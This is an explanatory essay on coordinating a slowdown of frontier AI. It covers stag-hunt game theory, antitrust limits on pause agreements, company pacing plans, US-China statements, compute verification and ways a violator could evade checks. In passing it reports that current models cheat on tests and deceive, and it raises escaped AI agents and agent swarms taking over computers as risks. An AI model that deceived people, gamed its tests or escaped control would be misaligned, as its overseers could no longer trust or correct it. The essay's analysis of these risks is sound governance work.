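Your best choice also depends on how much you value the futures in which people survive. Suppose, using invented values, that extinction is worth 0, a world order led by your country 100, one led by the rival 40, and a shared order 70. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the expected value of each combination of choices.

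| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 33 (the average of 50 and 16) | 50 (0.5 × 100) |
| You hold back | 16 (0.4 × 40) | 63 (0.9 × 70) |

The figure of 33 assumes that each side has an equal chance of winning a race. You do better to rush if your rival rushes (33 rather than 16) and to hold back if your rival holds back (63 rather than 50). A rival who sees its own position in the same way will reason the same way. Each side does best by copying the other, so a race and mutual restraint are both stable. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

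A stag hunt still requires trust. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if you think the rival is at least 57 percent likely to hold back too. If you could check on the rival and notice a rush early enough to catch up and make the race even, holding back against a rusher would be worth 33 instead of 16, so you would lose nothing by trying restraint first.

The result also depends on how much each side values the shared order. If you value it at less than about 56, mutual restraint is worth less to you than the 50 you would get by rushing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 37 and 56, you would still prefer mutual restraint to an even race. Below about 37, you would not want an agreement even if someone could enforce it. Worsening relations between two governments could therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without any change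 in the technology.

The incentives could also favor restraint more than in a stag hunt. Two rushed projects may be more dangerous than one, because either could go wrong. If an even race had an 80 percent chance of causing extinction, it would be worth only 14, and you would do better to hold back even if your rival rushed.

### What happens when one side doubts the danger

All of this assumes both sides accept Carlsmith's risk estimates. The next table uses the same invented values and changes only your estimate of the risk.

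| Your estimate of the risks | Rush alone | Both hold back | Both rush | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures | 50 | 63 | 33 | 16 |
| One fifth of those figures | 90 | 69 | 63 | 35 |
| No risk | 100 | 70 | 70 | 40 |

Someone who thinks the risks are a fifth as large faces a prisoner's dilemma. They would rush whatever the rival did, but they would still sign a binding agreement, because it is worth 69 to them and a race is worth 63. Someone who sees no risk would also rush whatever the rival did, and would gain nothing from an agreement. If they also thought their side had a 60 percent chance of winning, a race would be worth 76 to them and they would turn the agreement down.

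Carlsmith points out that such a player fits neither the stag hunt, because it races even when its rival holds back, nor the prisoner's dilemma, because it does not want everyone to slow down. One player like this can be enough to start a race, since the other side then does best by racing too. For advocates of a slowdown, persuading people of the danger is therefore at least as important as designing a treaty.

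Carlsmith notes that governments unconvinced of the risk of an AI takeover might still join an agreement because they fear bioterrorism or a rival's bid for military supremacy.

A cautious developer can also slow down alone. Carlsmith calls one way of doing this "burning a lead". A developer six months ahead, for example, can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. A cautious developer could also drop out of the race and do safety research that others can use, but the companies that stayed in would be as dangerous as before.

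### Leahy's few laboratories

In 2023 Connor Leahy said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that only the top laboratories mattered. He called them concentrated points of coordination and thought it was easier to coordinate with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, than with the US government. He was not very worried that the next tier of American companies would take over if the leaders slowed down, because the people who ran those companies did not want to kill everybody and somebody could simply talk to them. He said they would also obey a US government ban on developing human-level AI.

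Leahy doubted that the government would use this power well. He expected it to pay little attention until the Pentagon saw a national threat, and then to "break everything by default". It might fund only military applications, or turn AI safety into a quarrel between left and right. Somebody who had worked in the defence industry told him that the military was held back from using AI mainly because nobody could explain what the systems were doing, so even good research that explained them would speed up their adoption. Leahy still thought that officials were worth talking to, and that governments could at least avoid stupid choices.

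He said that Chinese laboratories were too far behind to matter, although he allowed that they would matter more if powerful AI took longer to arrive. That assessment is now out of date. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so an agreement among American companies alone would probably gain little more time than that.

The point about a few laboratories has held up better. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, asks what is stopping Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic from coordinating. All four say that AI poses a huge risk, and they could discuss it together. Grace accepts that an ordinary person would face obstacles but wonders why these four would.

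One reason is that each of the four leading developers has to trust three rivals to slow down, instead of one. With the values in the first table, a developer would have to be 57 percent confident that all three would do so, which requires about 83 percent confidence in each if they decide independently. The four also answer to investors, and American law may forbid the most useful kinds of agreement between them.

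Carlsmith puts more hope in governments than Leahy did, at least within a single country. One of a government's ordinary jobs is to help private actors coordinate when they cannot do so themselves, and a national regulator can stop all the companies in its territory at once. He thinks coordination between countries is much harder because there is no comparable authority above them, and he is not sure that anyone should want one.

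### Technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the historical record does not support the common assumption that nobody can stop a valuable technology. She noticed that people who feared extinction from AI were willing to attempt the enormous task of building a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She had no firm view on which measures to slow AI were worth taking, but thought the first guess should be that some probably were.

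She lists technologies that appear to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. Biologists who worked on early techniques for combining DNA from different organisms organized a moratorium on some of their own experiments, then agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar Conference. Countries have barely pursued genetic changes to human embryos, although such changes could make a country more competitive and no international agreement explains the restraint. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

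Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks in hindsight. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

The list shows that restraint is possible, but it doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace chose cases in which it had happened. AI also differs from most of them. Biologists had no prospect of earning trillions of dollars by cloning people, whereas Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Embryo editing would take decades to make a country more competitive, while a better AI model can win customers within days. The pressure that was too weak to produce penicillin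 in the 1930s is plainly strong in AI.

Some restraint was also a mistake. Grace says the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The case supports her claim that societies can hold back valuable technologies, but it also shows that excessive caution can do harm.

Grace argues more broadly that coordination rarely takes a world government. No treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, because nearly everyone can see that it would be bad for them, and almost nobody does it. If developers became convinced that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them too, they would have as little reason to build it. Professional customs can help where interests conflict. Before the atomic bomb, Leo Szilard and other physicists tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.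 Under their arrangement, journals recorded who had made a discovery without publishing the details, so scientists could keep their work secret and still get credit for it.

She also objects to dismissing a slowdown as worthless because it cannot last forever. An extra year is worth having if people use it well, and Amodei later used the same test to judge whether a slowdown makes sense.

### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's plan

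In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the companies' lack of assurance that others would follow. The letter is good evidence that a public appeal does little by itself, but weaker evidence about an agreement that lets companies check each other's compliance, because nobody offered them one.

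Amodei has a different reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. He thinks nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers can study the problem directly, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The argument is persuasive about alignment research but has little bearing on other uses of the time. Governments could have spent the months after March 2023 on inspection rules or defences against pandemics, neither of which required a more capable model.

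Support for slowing down grew within the industry during 2026. In June the Anthropic Institute, the company's policy research arm, wrote about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Felstead quotes the institute's statement that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is how a player in a stag hunt should behave. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The petition did not specify when they should be used.

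Amodei published his own plan in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. In 6 to 12 months, he feared, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

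1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks already have supervisors who work inside them in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

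Amodei committed Anthropic only to the step on evaluators, and the other steps depended on other people. He said Anthropic would take that step whatever its competitors did, and he asked governments to require the same of competitors. By "pacing" he meant that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It called for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

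Amodei hopes competition can reward caution. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In the race model, this would make holding back more attractive. But he admits that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

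Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A company in that position might gain from a rule that kept its competitors from catching up. This is a reason to want someone else to set the pace, but not much of a reason to doubt the danger. Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also responded favourably to the plan.

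Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but hardly argues for it. The assertion matters because a modest slowdown may be enough if careful work can make the risks very small, but would only briefly delay disaster if alignment turns out to be much harder.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

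Even if the heads of the American companies trusted each other completely, their lawyers might tell them not to sign an agreement to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons behind them. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

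Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance.
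- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend. However, one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it automatically.

The features that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an illegal agreement existed. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, but a company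 that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the uncertainty could also deter companies from milder kinds of cooperation, such as testing each other's models, sharing information about dangers or pooling resources, even when the public would clearly benefit.

Hanley and Rao (2026) do not regard antitrust law as the real obstacle, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* they call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agreed to limit progress could also save money on development and keep out newcomers. Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, explain when they would tolerate a safety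 pause. It would be cleaner for Congress to require developers to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but Felstead does not expect such a law soon.

### OpenAI's capability limits

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety measures improve and people become more capable. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

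A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each piece of text, a model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If the probability it assigned to what actually came next averages one in ten (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, which would be about 2.3 in this example.

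Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Because each company would make its own commitment, the plan resembles the version of a pause with the least legal risk. Like that version, it is weak because a company could change its mind.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

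A limit on pre-training loss would not account for much of a model's skill at coding and science, because that skill comes from reinforcement learning, which begins after researchers measure the loss. Two models with the same pre-training loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A company that had reached the limit could stop pre-training and put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning, making the model stronger without violating the limit. This shift could make AI more dangerous, because reinforcement learning may teach models to cheat on their tests.

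In 2023, Leahy predicted that loss would keep improving smoothly while models suddenly gained new abilities. He noted that GPT-4's loss was not much lower than GPT-3's, even though GPT-4 could do far more. If he is right, regulators would have trouble choosing a loss threshold in advance. Loss could still serve as one measurement among several, as Pachocki intended. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures.

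### What companies have done so far

Most of the proposals have not been carried out, but companies have acted on a few. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators. In September it also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures for how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' loss over time, which companies rarely share.

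An early outside assessment shows how competition limits this openness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without this evidence competitors cannot fully check the work before deciding whether to trust it.

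Anthropic has also slowed down slightly on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. These delays do set back a company in a race, but only slightly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks and about 9 percent in 14 days. Anthropic can also still improve its existing models during the delay.

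Neither company has adopted a capability limit shared with its competitors. The most widely signed agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu summarizes its message as an instruction to press ahead, so the accord may make the race safer but does not slow it. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as solved.

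### What governments have said and agreed

Trump's position is hard to place in the race model. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as someone who saw no risk would, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. That sounds more like a player who would hold back if the rival did. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports. These remarks may be partly for bargaining or for voters, but they give foreign governments little reason to be confident that Washington would keep to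 a slowdown.

After Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an escaped Chinese AI agent attacked an American network and Beijing needed to explain that it had not ordered the attack. It does not commit either country to develop AI more slowly.

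Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The statements suggest that both governments see some danger, which is more than the most pessimistic version of the model assumes. But neither government has promised to limit training, and a promise about military decisions would not restrict what either country's companies can build.

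American policy could make a deeper agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, and he says a coordinated slowdown need not cost the United States its lead. To China, a slowdown that preserved an American lead would look more like an American order than a shared one. If China valued that outcome at 50 instead of 70, with everything else as in the first table, mutual restraint would be worth 45 to it and rushing alone would be worth 50. China would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would do better by rushing even if it trusted the United States to hold back. Giving up the American lead would create the opposite problem, because the United States would fear what an authoritarian government might do with it.

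Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a government that is certain its rival will cheat has good reason to race, and its racing gives the rival the same reason. He doubts that cooperation between the two countries will be easy, but he thinks it is worth attempting before anyone decides it is impossible.

Some researchers would start with domestic regulation instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group's long-term plan puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks the reverse order may be better in practice. Binding US rules could make an American promise to slow down more credible to other countries, but they would also let foreign developers catch up if no agreement followed.

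Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November, the day Altman and Amodei published their latest proposals, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

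The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it. Principles are also easier to agree on than limits, and a requirement to disclose incidents could give governments some of the shared evidence they lack. But the compact is only a proposal, and its four subjects do not include a limit on how fast AI advances. If the current trend continued through 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, AI models would be able to complete tasks about ten times as long at the end of the year as at the start.

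## Checking and enforcing a slowdown

A country or company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. After the employees' petition of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted neutral checks that would hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. A few weeks later, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME on a small group of engineers working on technology for such checks. Most of these tools monitor compute.

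### Why chips are the point of control

Frontier training still takes many thousands of specialized chips, which somebody has to make, sell, house and power. This makes it easier to monitor than new algorithms, which researchers can keep in their heads, or finished models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy. A brief from the United Nations (2025) adds that inspectors can measure compute and that only a small number of companies have a significant amount of it.

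A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip circuits, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most advanced AI chips. A government with influence over these companies can find out where new chips go or block shipments. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but it has much less influence over chips that China makes itself, so a full count of chips would also require access to Chinese factories.

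Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, while 16 of them need only about 22 kilowatts.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, presents a draft treaty based on these facts. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller runs. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, which took four to five times the legal maximum to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth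 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

Sixteen H100s, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about half its peak speed), would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster would therefore be nearly useless for a forbidden run, at least at first.

### How the checks would work

The first step is for countries to declare their chips and the sites that house them, and for companies to report how they use the chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, including the type of work, the model and the number of chip-hours, and then publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 percent of its compute to make models more capable. Under an agreement, it would use 20 percent for that and 51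 percent to serve customers. Companies already track their compute closely, and Anthropic has published some figures voluntarily. An international register of chips and sites is still a proposal.

Inspectors would then confirm the count. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, comparing these with the declarations, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. These records exist, but no international body has the authority to collect them.

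The count of chips has to be very accurate. If inspectors traced 98 percent of ten million H100s, the remaining 200,000 could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Some chips are already hard to trace. Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that smugglers had moved Nvidia chips to China and Russia.

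The third step is to check what the chips are doing. The 50,000 chips in a building might be answering customers' questions or training a new model. One crude safeguard, suggested in *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is to slow the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so chips with slow connections could still run models but not train large ones.

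Engineers are also developing a more precise check called *recomputation*. A device called a tap, placed on the network cable, records a short fingerprint of the data going in and out. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but if anyone alters the data, they will no longer match it. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random. The owner loads the matching data and the approved model onto a sealed machine in the same building. The machine repeats the work and reports only whether the results match. The inspectors learn whether the owner told the truth without seeing the model or the customers' data.

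A few hundred random checks can catch even rare violations. If a fraction q of the jobs breaks the rules, the chance that n checks all miss the violation is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1 percent of jobs in violation, 300 checks have only about a 5 percent chance of missing it, whatever the size of the data centre. But the checks cover only work that passes through the tap. To catch a chip that does secret work and stores the results in its own memory, inspectors would also need to wipe the memory and compare power use with the declared work.

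The verification methods are all still prototypes. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes a pilot system for recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is also working on network taps, power analysis and memory wipes. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including negative ones. These are sensible first tests, but checking one rack in a friendly laboratory is much easier than checking 100,000 chips that belong to a hostile state. Cankaya, a researcher in the field, writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the demonstrations are still at a very early stage and that the work lacks people, money and coordination.

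Much of the recent work aims to prove that chips run only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against relying on this alone. Such proof would support a complete pause in training, but a slowdown that allows some training needs a way to check the training itself, which is probably harder. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does for customers.

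### Inspectors without new technology

AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need to wait for any of these tools. Under its proposal, called *whole-lab inspection*, American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs, code and compute records, and they could also question employees and visit the data centres. They could look first at the jobs that use the most compute, and limit how long AI agents work without supervision. AI systems would help them read the records.

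One objection is that a company would reveal its trade secrets to a rival state. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal them anyway. This is only partly convincing, because a company that expects to lose some secrets still has good reason to protect the rest. Anthropic kept sensitive evidence out of even METR's published assessment. Reviewers would also have a large amount of material to read, and AI systems that help with the reading make mistakes, as METR's investigators found after the Hugging Face incident.

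David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, is less optimistic about acting immediately. David expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The disagreement with AI Frontiers is mostly about secrecy. Inspectors need few new instruments unless either government refuses to let them see everything, in which case those instruments become essential.

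In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, treat oversight, technical proofs and controls built into infrastructure as complementary. They say that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing.

### Hidden sites and responses to cheating

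A country can report honestly on its declared sites and still hide others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need the suspected country's permission from those that need little or none. Intelligence agencies already have many methods of the second kind, including satellites and informants. Challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice, need permission, and no AI treaty yet gives anyone the right to make them.

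Remote methods would produce many false alarms. Suppose one in 200 large industrial sites hides an AI data centre, and analysts flag 90 percent of those sites and 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 sites, they would flag four or five hidden data centres and about 50 ordinary factories and warehouses. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct, so a government that punished every flagged site would usually be wrong. The flags would still be useful because inspectors could visit about 54 sites instead of 1,000.

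Once inspectors confirm a violation, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allow countries to escalate to disrupting the forbidden project. The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council that could later admit other members. Governments already have sanctions and cyberweapons, but the council is only a proposal, and with two members it could easily deadlock if one accused the other.

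*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a broader deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The deal would make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and deliberately create "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but gives no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because two governments may disagree about whether the same evidence shows cheating.

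### A halt, a brake or a threat

The main proposals for slowing AI differ in what would set them off and who would enforce them.

| | Halt | Research cap and deployment tax | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Political agreement, before anyone trains a dangerous model | Evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment or AI that rapidly speeds up its own development | A rival's project threatens the balance of power |
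| Limits | No training above 10²⁴ operations and no research towards superintelligence | A yearly cap on each company's research compute, a tax just below the cap, and a cap on single training runs | None in writing; each state decides what it will tolerate |
| Enforcement | Inspections, then sanctions, then disruption of the project | A central body audits compute records and collects the tax | Cyberattacks and other sabotage |

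In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI argue that governments should build an *off switch* and eventually use it to halt AI development. The switch consists of the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop development on demand. A government that rejects a halt today might still want the switch, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism.

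Like Barnett in *The Closing Window*, Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. The halt could last for decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, though leaders might also want to deal with misuse and unemployment first. The treaty has to be global because a pause by only some countries would gain little time. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the US and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

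felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, objects that a short pause can come at the wrong time. Preparation is most useful just before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can study models that nearly have it. A pause long before then only postpones this period and may even shorten it, because chips and algorithms keep improving and progress speeds up when the pause ends. This stored-up progress is called an *overhang*. At the 3.5-fold yearly fall in training costs estimated earlier, a developer could buy about 1.9 times as much training for the same money after a six-month pause.

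The alternative is a set of controls that governments can tighten or loosen. A cap covers all the compute a company uses for research, because the final training run takes only about a tenth of it, by one estimate, and most new algorithms come from the rest. A tax makes growth more expensive as the company approaches the cap, and a limit on single runs keeps it from putting its whole allowance into one giant model. A company could earn a larger allowance by making a convincing case that it can manage faster progress safely.

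The deployment tax would rise with the capability of the model and is mainly a response to unemployment. It could do little about catastrophic misuse, which depends more on how capable a model is than on how many people use it. Businesses could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own machines. felipecalerof isn't sure that a slowdown is desirable, and thinks the United States could act alone only if its lead over China grew. As long as Chinese models are only months behind, the research cap would need an international agreement too.

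Deterrence does not require an agreement between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which a state holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any project that might let it dominate them. An article in AI Frontiers describes sabotage as a fallback if inspections fail, with examples such as poisoning training data, attacking chips with malicious software and disrupting key suppliers.

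Barnett and Scher point out that relying on states to sabotage each other's AI projects works only if laboratories are secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but insecure enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. That conflicts with the widely shared advice to protect model weights from governments as well as criminals. They also rate the risk of war as high. They favour a different plan, but the worry is reasonable, because a country whose data centre suddenly failed might not know whether to expect a larger attack.

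A government could make a milder threat, such as restricting trade. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to bring about a mutual deal. In the earlier example, China valued mutual restraint at 45 and rushing alone at 50. A trade penalty worth more than 5 would make restraint the better choice for China, provided it believed the threat and didn't retaliate.

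### Better algorithms and smaller sites

Better algorithms weaken every plan that relies on compute. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the number of operations needed to train a given model. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, and the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in less than three weeks instead of four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the invention of the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

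The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training, although its authors say they dislike doing so. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers could reveal most violations. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Detecting banned research is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few people can develop an idea in private, and AI systems that do research could make the number of skilled humans a poor guide to how much research is happening.

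A cap on research compute slows the search for better algorithms without banning it. But published research would continue to spread, and the cap would limit only the leading companies while others caught up. *AI 2040* proposes making research public, which would spread new methods even faster. This would help outsiders check safety but also make cheating easier. Better algorithms also weaken deterrence by sabotage, because spies are less likely to find a project that needs fewer chips.

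A violator could also divide the work among small sites. One hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. If they trained as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. Even if slow connections wasted 90 percent of their time, they would need less than five months. No single site would use enough electricity to look suspicious, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, network traffic and informants. Chips sold before the agreement would be especially useful to a violator, because their owners may have resold them without leaving a clear record.

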